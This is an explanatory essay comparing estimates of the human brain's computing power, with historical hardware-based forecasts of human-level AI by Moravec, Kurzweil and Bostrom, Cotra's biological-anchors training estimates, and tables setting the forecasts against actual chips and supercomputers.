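A simple model uses one operation to add a synapse's effect to the receiving neuron, so the allowance of 100 leaves room for complications. A million FLOP/s per neuron would be enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates how charged atoms flow through channels in the cell's membrane. Carlsmith expected many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

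Most of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the roadmap's spiking model comes from how often they count computation at each synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom updated every synapse a thousand times per second, whether or not it was active. Carlsmith counted computation only when a spike arrived, which by his figures happens at most about once per second at a typical synapse.

Carlsmith also tried to check his main range with methods that don't depend on counting synapses. One used an image classifier that needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, which the classifier could do with 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that matching human performance fully would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by that share gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. With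 more extreme guesses, the answer ranged from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He called these inputs "very made-up", so the result only weakly supports his main range.

Another check used the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could therefore do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, and fewer if it erased more. Matching a brain could in principle take more than this, because the brain may work in steps that erase very little information. But several of the experts were confident that it takes far less.

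Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. He also warned that he is not a neuroscientist and that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. I would give that warning more weight if the other methods had been more independent of his guesses.

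### Two models from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out what two models would need at the scale of a whole human brain. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their input, slowly lose charge and fire at a threshold. Each spike that reaches a synapse produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve. This model leaves out the shape of the neuron, so it can't represent computing in the dendrites, and its synapses don't weaken with use.

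The more complex model divides each neuron into five compartments and applies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to each. Five compartments are probably enough to capture some of the computing done in dendrites, though a highly detailed model might need hundreds. The model's synapses have a limited supply of transmitter that runs down with frequent use and then recovers. Both models omit glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators (chemicals that influence whole groups of neurons). They also omit lasting changes in the synapses, so neither could form a new memory.

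*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), puts the requirement for a human-scale simulation at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the five-compartment model and attributes 98 per cent of it to synapses. With the post's count of 170 trillion synapses, that is about 80,000 operations per second for each synapse, because the model updates every synapse 10,000 times per second and each update takes about eight operations.

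A program can save most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would cut the total by a factor of about 100 or more. The forum post estimates 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even with an allowance for learning. Schons says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that simulating a human brain with the simplest kind of neuron would take about 20,000 GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data.

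### The estimates beside today's hardware

| Estimate or machine | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | about 3 × 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly signals between cells | 10¹⁵ (range 10¹³–10¹⁷) |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Same function as each brain region | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | Connections × rate | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | Neurons at their maximum firing rate | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ |
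| Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | Human-scale simulation | about 10¹⁹ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Detailed copy of synaptic events | 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | From groups of neurons to protein complexes | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ |
| **Nvidia H100 chip** | 32-bit arithmetic | 6.7 × 10¹³ |
| **Nvidia H100 chip** | 16-bit arithmetic | about 10¹⁵ |
| **El Capitan supercomputer** | 64-bit arithmetic, standard test | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
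| **100,000 H100 chips** | 16-bit arithmetic | about 10²⁰ |

People still count AI hardware in H100s, although the H100 is no longer Nvidia's fastest chip. With low-precision numbers, a single H100 reaches Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. El Capitan would be about eight times too slow to run the five-compartment model in real time if the model updated every synapse at every step. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, such as the one xAI has built, would in theory be fast enough, but it would still be a hundred times too slow for the roadmap's model of electrical activity within neurons.

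Matching a brain also requires enough memory. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes for 100 trillion synapses. One H100 might be fast enough to run a brain, but it has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding all the synapses would take 1,250 H100s.

### Dendrites, learning and chemistry

Many neuroscientists suspect that simple models leave out some of the brain's computing. A point neuron just adds up its input, but the branches of a real dendrite can respond to particular combinations of signals before anything reaches the cell body, so a single neuron may behave more like a small network. Carlsmith mentions a deep neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to imitate one neuron. If every neuron in the brain needed a network like that, the total would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s (10¹⁰ per neuron), which is 10,000 times the most that Carlsmith allowed. But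 the network shows only that this much computing is enough to imitate a neuron. A model that needs less computing might do equally well.

The amount of computation that dendrites would add also depends on how the program handles synapses. Neurons account for only 2 per cent of the computation in the five-compartment model, so giving each neuron 100 compartments would raise the total by less than 40 per cent, even though the neurons themselves would need twenty times as much. If the program updated synapses only when spikes arrived, neurons would account for most of the computation, and the same change could multiply the total almost twentyfold.

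The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate. Carlsmith thought it probably fits within his range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow and so need fewer updates, but he called it a significant source of uncertainty. He made a similar argument about neuromodulators, glia and other kinds of signalling, which may well be essential to how the brain works but tend to be slower, less precise or less common than spikes. If tracking slow chemical signals took 1,000 operations per neuron per second, a model with 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for this, a tenth of his central estimate.

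Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for small molecules is 10²⁵ because they assumed that a model would track a hundred substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments and update them 10,000 times per second. Simulating chemistry could therefore take almost no extra computing or an overwhelming amount, depending on whether its fine detail affects behaviour, which nobody knows yet.

### Operations in a brain and in a chip

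A more basic objection is that brains don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that a neuron's behaviour can depend on the exact timing of signals and on its chemical surroundings, and is partly random. One can describe the arrival of a spike as one operation, a hundred, or thousands of small steps in a chemical reaction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as a rough unit, but concedes that the question of how much computing a brain does "has no canonical answer".

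Carlsmith agrees that it makes little sense to look for a single number of FLOP/s equivalent to a brain, and compares this to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. But an engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that carries the same traffic, and Carlsmith's estimates are of this kind. They require only that some program could do the brain's tasks with that much arithmetic, even if nothing in the brain resembles a FLOP.

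This answers the objection in principle, but the estimates are still unreliable. Researchers can't yet record all of a neuron's inputs in a living brain, so they can't test whether a simple model of the neuron is good enough. With so little data, an estimate depends largely on the expert's starting point. Carlsmith found that some experts started with simple models that had worked reasonably well and wanted evidence before adding anything, while others started with the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before leaving anything out.

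### Doing the job without copying the brain

The main argument for low estimates is that one machine can do the same job as another without reproducing the other's parts. The 6502, a processor from the 1970s, had about 3,500 transistors and typically ran at a million cycles per second. A program that updated every transistor once per cycle would need 3.5 billion updates per second. But the chip carried out fewer than a million instructions per second, so a program that imitated the instructions instead of the transistors could need thousands of times less computing, and an estimate of the chip's abilities based on its number of parts would be far too high.

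Similarly, a model of the brain may need less computing if it doesn't have to include every neuron, since neurons are noisy and many of them seem to do overlapping work. The brain also had to evolve from living cells that ran on little energy, without ever being redesigned from scratch. Carlsmith found these reasons for an estimate below his range more convincing than the reasons for one above it.

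Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, went further in 2018. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, he thought that computers capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already exceeded the brain's basic functional capacity. Comparisons like this have the same weakness as Carlsmith's check with the image classifier. Someone has to guess what share of the brain a task occupies, and the visual cortex does much more than name what is in a picture. The chip example also depends on knowing what the instructions are. Neuroscientists don't know what task most of the brain's circuits perform, so they can't yet say how much less computing it would take to do the same task another way.

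## How were hardware trends used to predict human-level AI?

Around the turn of the century, Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom combined estimates of the brain's computing power with the falling price of computers to predict when hardware would match the brain. Most of their dates fell between 2004 and 2030, and Moravec's and Bostrom's have turned out roughly right. To predict human-level AI as well, they had to assume that the obstacle to AI had been a shortage of computing power. Moravec argued for this assumption using the history of his own field.

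### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI researchers promised a great deal in the 1950s and had delivered little of it by 1990. Moravec blamed their computers, which ran AI programs at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, even though general computing power grew about 100,000-fold in that time.

In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec writes that AI labs used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. By 1990, 1 MIPS cost $1,000. The price had halved about thirteen times in 25 years, close to the two-year pace of Moore's law. AI researchers got the full benefit of the trend through cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

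Money was the main reason AI researchers kept using computers of about 1 MIPS. The US government funded AI generously after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, then cut back in the 1970s, and in the 1980s a growing number of research groups had to share a modest budget. But many researchers also believed that 1 MIPS was enough. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, attributed this belief to how fast early computers did arithmetic. They did the work of thousands of clerks, so they seemed far more powerful than brains. But people are extremely inefficient at arithmetic, and use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit per second.

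Vision researchers got a different impression. On a 1-MIPS computer, a single image filled the memory and serious analysis took hours. In 1980, Stanford's experimental robot cart needed five hours to find its way across 30 metres.

After 1990, the machines in AI labs got faster rather than cheaper. Typical programs ran at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and they began to succeed at tasks that earlier researchers had been unable to automate. Robots mapped office corridors and drove across country. When computers ran at 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-made descriptions of letter shapes. At 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

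This history affects what we can infer from AI's failures. If researchers had only ever had a hundred-millionth of the brain's computing power, we can learn very little from their failures about how hard AI would be on adequate hardware, whereas thirty years of failure by clever people with adequate computers would probably be a reason to expect more failure. Bostrom drew the same conclusion, writing that the computers of the 1970s had about the power of an insect's nervous system and achieved about an insect's level of intelligence.

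This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the early failures prove AI is impossible. It is a weaker reason to expect success, because AI might have lacked other things too.

### Hanson's challenge

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned Moravec's link between hardware and progress in AI by asking whose computers mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the fastest computer that any AI researcher could use, Moravec had to show that none of them had access to much more than 1 MIPS before 1990, but Hanson thought some labs had used Connection Machines, which contained thousands of small processors.

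Moravec had tried one. In 1992 he adapted his robot's mapping program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors in half a dozen ways, and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, because the processors spent so long communicating. The workstation on his desk did 20. Real supercomputers were beyond any AI budget. He agreed that taking the equipment of 99 per cent of AI labs and giving it to the other 1 per cent would give those few a hundredfold increase, worth about seven years of progress. But he thought the political fallout would cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that they would still come out ahead. (A tenfold increase is worth a little over three years.)

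Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few people suddenly received enormous computers, and he built a small model of the trade-off. A researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The total spent on computers stays the same:

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Hardware is sufficient in |
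|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | year 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | year 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | year 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | year 14 |

Firing 99 per cent of the researchers and giving their computing budgets to the rest would save only six years, because doubling someone's computing budget does no more than waiting one year. The remaining ten would have 140 person-years to make the discoveries that the full thousand could make in 20,000. Moravec didn't think they could do it, because building AI takes a lot of trial and error and many useful discoveries depend on luck.

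Hanson replied that the model left out the most important information for finding the best plan: how many trials AI needs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. If adding researchers never brought diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day.

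Moravec's answer is reasonable, but it weakens his forecast. If AI needs both fast computers and a large body of research, the price curve predicts only when the computers will be available.

Hanson also suspected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples in chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many researchers had avoided these fields because they thought progress in them depended on processor speed. They preferred problems they thought were limited mainly by a lack of knowledge, and nobody had shown that faster machines would solve those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous speed and an enormous store of knowledge. When Hanson asked whether that knowledge would grow as fast as hardware improved, Moravec said only that computing power was the limiting factor under current circumstances.

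The physicist Włodzisław Duch similarly objected that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second but had achieved little. Moravec answered that the brains of mice and humans differ in size by a factor of only 1,000, while AI's computers had fallen short of the brain by a factor of 100 million. That is a strong reply to people who thought the old computers were good enough, but it doesn't show that anyone would know how to use better ones.

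### The 1998 forecast as a calculation

Moravec thought that matching a human brain would take 100 million MIPS, and AI programs in 1998 had about 500. The number of doublings needed to close the gap was therefore

log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 500) = log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6

According to Moravec, computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. The table shows when the gap would close at each of these rates, and how the date changes if the brain needs a thousand times less or more than he thought:

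| Doubling time | 100,000 MIPS | 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 100 billion MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2006 | 2016 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 2009 | 2024 | 2039 |
| 2 years | 2013 | 2033 | 2053 |

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. This is later than the yearly doubling he described would suggest, partly because he wanted a machine that cost only $1,000. Intentionally or not, he left room for a slowdown, because computing power had to double only every 1.8 years to get from 500 MIPS to his target by 2030.

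A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the predicted date by ten years at the fastest rate of hardware improvement and twenty at the slowest. Bostrom calculated that a tenfold increase in his upper estimate would add only three to five years. Moravec's estimates rose a hundredfold, from a trillion operations per second in 1974 to 10 trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. He recalled in 2004 that he could still keep his date of about 2030 after the last increase, because newer price data showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

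This made the method persuasive. A critic could argue that Moravec had underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand and still end up with a date that many of his readers would live to see. To reject the forecast, the critic had to argue that the trend would stop or that computing power wasn't what AI lacked, not just point out complications in the neuron. John McCarthy held the second view but did not dispute the trend. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), written for the publisher, he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate", but he wanted Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking.

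But the logarithm reduces only the effect of errors in the estimate of the computing power required. A slower trend still lengthens the whole wait, and if the software takes forty years longer than the hardware, AI arrives forty years late even if the estimate was accurate. A very large error in the estimate can also cause a long delay. If a program had to track individual molecules, as in the most extreme model in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, the hardware would need almost 100 more doublings, which would add nearly two centuries at the two-year rate.

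If changing the brain estimate a thousandfold makes so little difference to the predicted date, then the date depends mostly on the price of computers, and careful study of the brain does little to improve the prediction.

### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) predicted "truly smart machines by 2010", mainly by analogy with evolution. He noted that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, a similar period to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million years to reach humans. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920 and computers by 1950. He expected semi-intelligent machines by 1980, and another thirty-year step gave the 2010 date.

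In his later and better-known book, *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec thought a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations per second. If the trend continued, he wrote, supercomputers costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. He headed the section "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. In the book's opening sentence, which Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted, he allowed another decade for such robots to become common: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has cited the book as a prediction of human-level AI in 2010, but Moravec gave that date only for the hardware.

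By then, Moravec had given up the idea that AI would follow as soon as any computer in the world was fast enough, which Yudkowsky's reading assumes. Moravec recalled that in the early 1970s he had hoped for an AI programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, and by the end of that decade for a single supercomputer. By the mid-1980s, even the supercomputer seemed unlikely, so he looked for the date when ordinary researchers could afford the hardware.

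### How the dates moved

In 1998, Moravec compared the progress of computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. He said it had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and would cover the highest peaks (locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction) within another half century. In his replies to the commentators he gave an earlier date, saying he was working patiently "towards AI around 2020".

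Later he became more cautious. Moravec (2003) expected robots to reach human-scale intelligence before 2050. The introduction to his article in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) says that robots will start to rival human intelligence by 2050, using computers that execute 100 trillion instructions per second, the same computing power he had expected in home computers before 2030. His date for the hardware had hardly changed since 1988, but his date for the intelligence was now one or two decades later.

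Kurzweil's hardware target was two hundred times Moravec's. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he expected $1,000 to buy the required 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that a "singularity" would come in 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed that of all humans combined.

Bostrom asked when the best supercomputers would be fast enough for human-level AI, whatever they cost. He started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which did 1.5 trillion operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008. Between 2015 and 2024, they would reach 10¹⁷, which Bostrom thought was enough to simulate every neuron individually. AI researchers might have to wait up to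 ten years longer to use such machines.

Unlike Moravec, Bostrom estimated a separate date for the software. He thought neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to imitate them by about 2012, but called this "a wild guess". He presented the paper as a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century. In 2008 he added that there was also a case against, and put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

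### The revival of general AI

In the 1990s, most AI researchers worked on narrow problems, and many were embarrassed by the earlier talk of thinking machines. The hardware argument gave those who still wanted to build a general intelligence a reason to think it was time to try.

Hugo de Garis, who led a "brain builder" group at the Starlab laboratory in Brussels, relied openly on Moore's law. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), he announced an artificial brain with nearly 100 million artificial neurons and expected its successor to have a billion in about four years. At that pace, he would have reached 100 billion, his figure for the human brain, in about 2013. He expected Moore's law to continue until 2020, when engineers would be able to store one bit on a single atom.

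De Garis admitted that speed and size don't guarantee intelligence, and said his team still had to work out the brain's architecture. That was the harder problem, because a hundred million units do nothing useful until someone finds the right way to connect or train them. Starlab went bankrupt later in 2001, and de Garis continued his work in the United States and China.

Meanwhile, other researchers were forming a small community around the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of problems as people do. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term with a book he co-edited in 2007, and the first AGI conference took place in 2008. Bostrom noticed the growing interest that year but saw no major breakthrough. In 2010 de Garis, Goertzel and colleagues published a two-part survey of artificial brain projects around the world. One part covered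 large brain simulations and the other covered "cognitive architectures", programs that divide the work of a mind among components such as memory and planning.

The second group shows that faster computers weren't the only reason for the revival. Many people in the AGI community thought AI mainly needed a better overall design, and they objected more to the field's division into narrow specialities than to its computers. Neuroscience helped too. In 1998 Bostrom already pointed to better brain scanners, recordings from many neurons at once and new optimism among researchers who took their ideas from biology.

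Robots had also begun to succeed in public. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec mentions driverless cars that crossed 132 miles of desert in 2005 and others that drove in city traffic for half a day in 2007. Faster computers contributed to these successes, so it is hard to separate the effect of the successes from that of hardware.

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, took the hardware argument from this community into industry when he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. He has said he formed his expectations about AI after reading Kurzweil in about 2001.

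### How the hardware forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million | before 2010 | met by 2004, for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988: the same for $1,000 | 2030 | met by 2022, if graphics chips count |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ instructions per second in a home computer | before 2030 | roughly met by 2022, if graphics chips count |
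| Bostrom, 1998: 10¹⁴ operations per second in a supercomputer | 2004–2008 | met in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10¹⁷ operations per second in a supercomputer | 2015–2024 | met in 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 | about 2023 | missed by a factor of hundreds |

Moravec's early success came from Virginia Tech, where a team connected 1,100 Macintosh computers. For the later dates, *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) compares his forecast with Nvidia's 4090, a graphics card from 2022 that costs $2,000 to $4,000. The card does about 80 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 20 to 40 trillion per $1,000 before adjusting for inflation since 1988. Moravec's target of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is about 30 trillion FLOP/s by Grace's conversion, so a home computer with this card exceeds it.

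On the same figures, hardware fell short of Kurzweil's prediction by a factor of 500 to 1,000. Adjusting for inflation and counting the card's specialised AI circuits narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in the early 2040s. Kurzweil's target was higher than Moravec's, but he also expected prices to fall faster than they did.

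Moravec's prediction succeeds only if graphics chips are counted, and they reach these speeds only on work that can be divided into many similar parts. He had measured MIPS on ordinary processors. In the 1998 discussion, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested that programmable special-purpose chips might bring the hardware for AI much sooner. Moravec answered that their advantage might be fleeting, but for AI it has lasted.

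Moravec and Bostrom also expected memory to grow in proportion to speed, at about one byte for each operation per second. The 4090 has 24 gigabytes, roughly 3,000 times less than that ratio would give for its speed.

### How the forecasts of intelligence turned out

Moravec's short-term forecasts about robots did badly. In a 2000 article, he wrote that 5,000 MIPS would be enough for a "universal robot" with the mind of a lizard, which people could program to do almost any simple chore, and that it might arrive by 2010. Ordinary computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before then, but nobody had built the robot, which makes this a fairly clean test of his theory. He did better in the same article when he made the more modest prediction of robot vacuum cleaners that learn the layout of a home, recharge themselves and empty their own dust, which are now common.

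Moravec's long-term dates look much better. In late 2026, AI systems can talk about almost any subject, write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. They still can't do everything people can, particularly physical work, so human-level AI in Moravec's sense hasn't arrived. But 2028 and 2029 no longer seem absurd, and superhuman AI by 2033, which Bostrom made a case for, is still possible. When Moravec wrote in 1998, many experienced AI researchers found a wait of a few centuries more believable.

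Moravec expected robots to retrace the evolution of animals, from lizards through mice and monkeys to humans, and so to master movement before abstract thought. Instead, computers learned to converse and do mathematics while robots still struggled with housework. The *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* also notes that he hardly mentioned neural networks in the book, although they were popular at the time and are the basis of today's AI.

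Moravec was also wrong about who would pay. He expected AI to wait for cheap machines because nobody would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a project with such doubtful returns. Companies now spend about a billion dollars on a single large training run and give small teams of researchers enormous computers to use, which is close to what Hanson had proposed. The date when a $1,000 machine matches a brain therefore had little to do with when capable AI appeared. Moravec may have come close on the date partly because two errors offset each other. He underestimated both the computing needed to build AI, which was far more than a brain's worth, and companies' willingness to buy it.

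## Can the brain tell us how much computing is needed to train an AI?

The brain puts only very loose limits on how much computing it takes to train an AI. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate this from biology. Her central estimates ran from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations, depending on which biological process she compared with training, and she put the chance of a world-changing AI by 2052 at 50%. That date now looks much too late, mainly because training methods improved far faster than she assumed.

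### A fast computer without a mind

Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could do more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. If a humanlike AI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, Fugaku could have run ten of them. The blogger Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten (2022) why such AIs didn't already exist. They didn't because nobody had the program, and training one would take Fugaku about three million years if it requires 10³¹ operations.

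Earlier forecasters mostly left out the computing needed for training. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky explained that in Moravec's day people wrote a chess program and then simply ran it. Researchers couldn't train neural networks more than a few layers deep, so they had little reason to spend heavily on training. As late as 2007, the winning entry in a contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to use much more computing to build one much better model.

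Deep learning changed this. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 learned from more text than a person could read in a hundred lifetimes. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

### Four comparisons with biology

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that developers would use the methods of 2020, and dealt with later improvements separately. Her "anchors" are biological quantities that might be similar to the amount of computing needed for training.

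The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. Using Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and 32 years of life, this gives

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra raised this figure a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more examples than people do and babies inherit useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She still thought the anchor was unlikely to be right. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost only around $1 million, so if slightly larger training runs were enough, some company would probably have made a fortune from one already. She ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10²⁷, which raised the anchor's median to 10²⁸.

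The neural network anchor uses the brain only to set the size of the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative AI would need ten times the brain's computing power to run, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, since human designs are often less efficient than natural ones. Existing networks of that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger models need more examples, so she extrapolated from smaller ones to estimate how many:

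training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The "seconds per example", which Cotra called the horizon, measures how much experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while someone who starts a company may wait years. With a horizon of 32 seconds and the 10¹³ examples that Yudkowsky attributes to the model, the formula gives 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra used ranges instead of single numbers and got a median of 10³¹ FLOP. She also calculated versions with horizons of about nine hours and one year, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

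The genome anchor is based on the fact that the human genome doesn't specify every synapse. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, so Cotra tried using that as the number of parameters, 400,000 times fewer than in her neural network. The model would need far fewer examples, but each would last for years, because evolutionary feedback comes once a generation. She doubted that researchers could design such a compact model. Mice have genomes of about the same size, so by the same reasoning a mouse-like model that quickly learned new video games should have cost only about $2 million to train, but nobody had managed it.

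For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. She took the typical ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked Cotra's estimate of evolution's computing using the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. If living things turn energy into computing about as efficiently as the human body does, evolution could have used at most 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

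| Anchor | Median training compute, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights using her own judgement. Anchors that require less computing than the medium-horizon network get 35 per cent in total, and possibilities that require more also get 35 per cent. The overall median is therefore close to that of the medium-horizon network, and the strangest anchors, such as the one about worms, hardly affect it.

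### From operations to a date

Cotra needed to know how much computing developers could afford to turn these numbers into dates. Astral Codex Ten lists her main assumptions. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Better methods would halve the computing required every two to three years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of a country's GDP.

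Multiplying each year's budget by the FLOP per dollar gives the largest training run affordable that year. The probability for that year is the share of Cotra's weighted distribution, adjusted for better methods, that lies below this amount. It can't go above 90 per cent this century, because she assumed that AI would not arrive by 2100 if training it needed more computing than the evolution anchor.

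The medium-horizon network shows how this works. Suppose that better methods halve the requirement every 2.5 years, so that it halves twice by 2025:

- required in 2025: 3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 4 = 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP
- affordable in 2025: $10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- gap: about 19 million, or 24.2 doublings
- doublings per year: 0.5 (spending) + 0.4 (cheaper computing) + 0.4 (better methods) = 1.3
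- wait: 24.2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 19 years

This gives 2044. The short-horizon network would be affordable in about 2035. These aren't Cotra's own dates, since she used a more complicated spending curve and full probability distributions. Her combined result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. These are dates when someone could afford the training run, and a company would still have to carry it out. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

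Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 35 per cent by 2036. Her main reason was that AI wouldn't have to automate all of science to be transformative. If it could do most AI research, it could help build the systems that automate the rest. Short horizons are also more plausible for this work, because programming gives quick feedback. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten, a difference of about two and a half years at the pace in the worked example.

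One new finding pointed to a longer wait instead, and it exposed a weakness in Cotra's forecast. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Cotra had set the size of her hypothetical AI by comparison with the brain, so the finding meant that this AI would need more data and therefore more computing. Commenters on the update found this odd, because researchers had just learned how to get better results from the same amount of computing. The finding is a reason to expect a longer wait only if one is sure that the AI has to be about as large as a brain.

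### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was a "trick that never works". He pointed out that nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. That comparison is obviously useless, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. They probably use computing in very different ways too, and comparing their computing seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either would produce intelligence.

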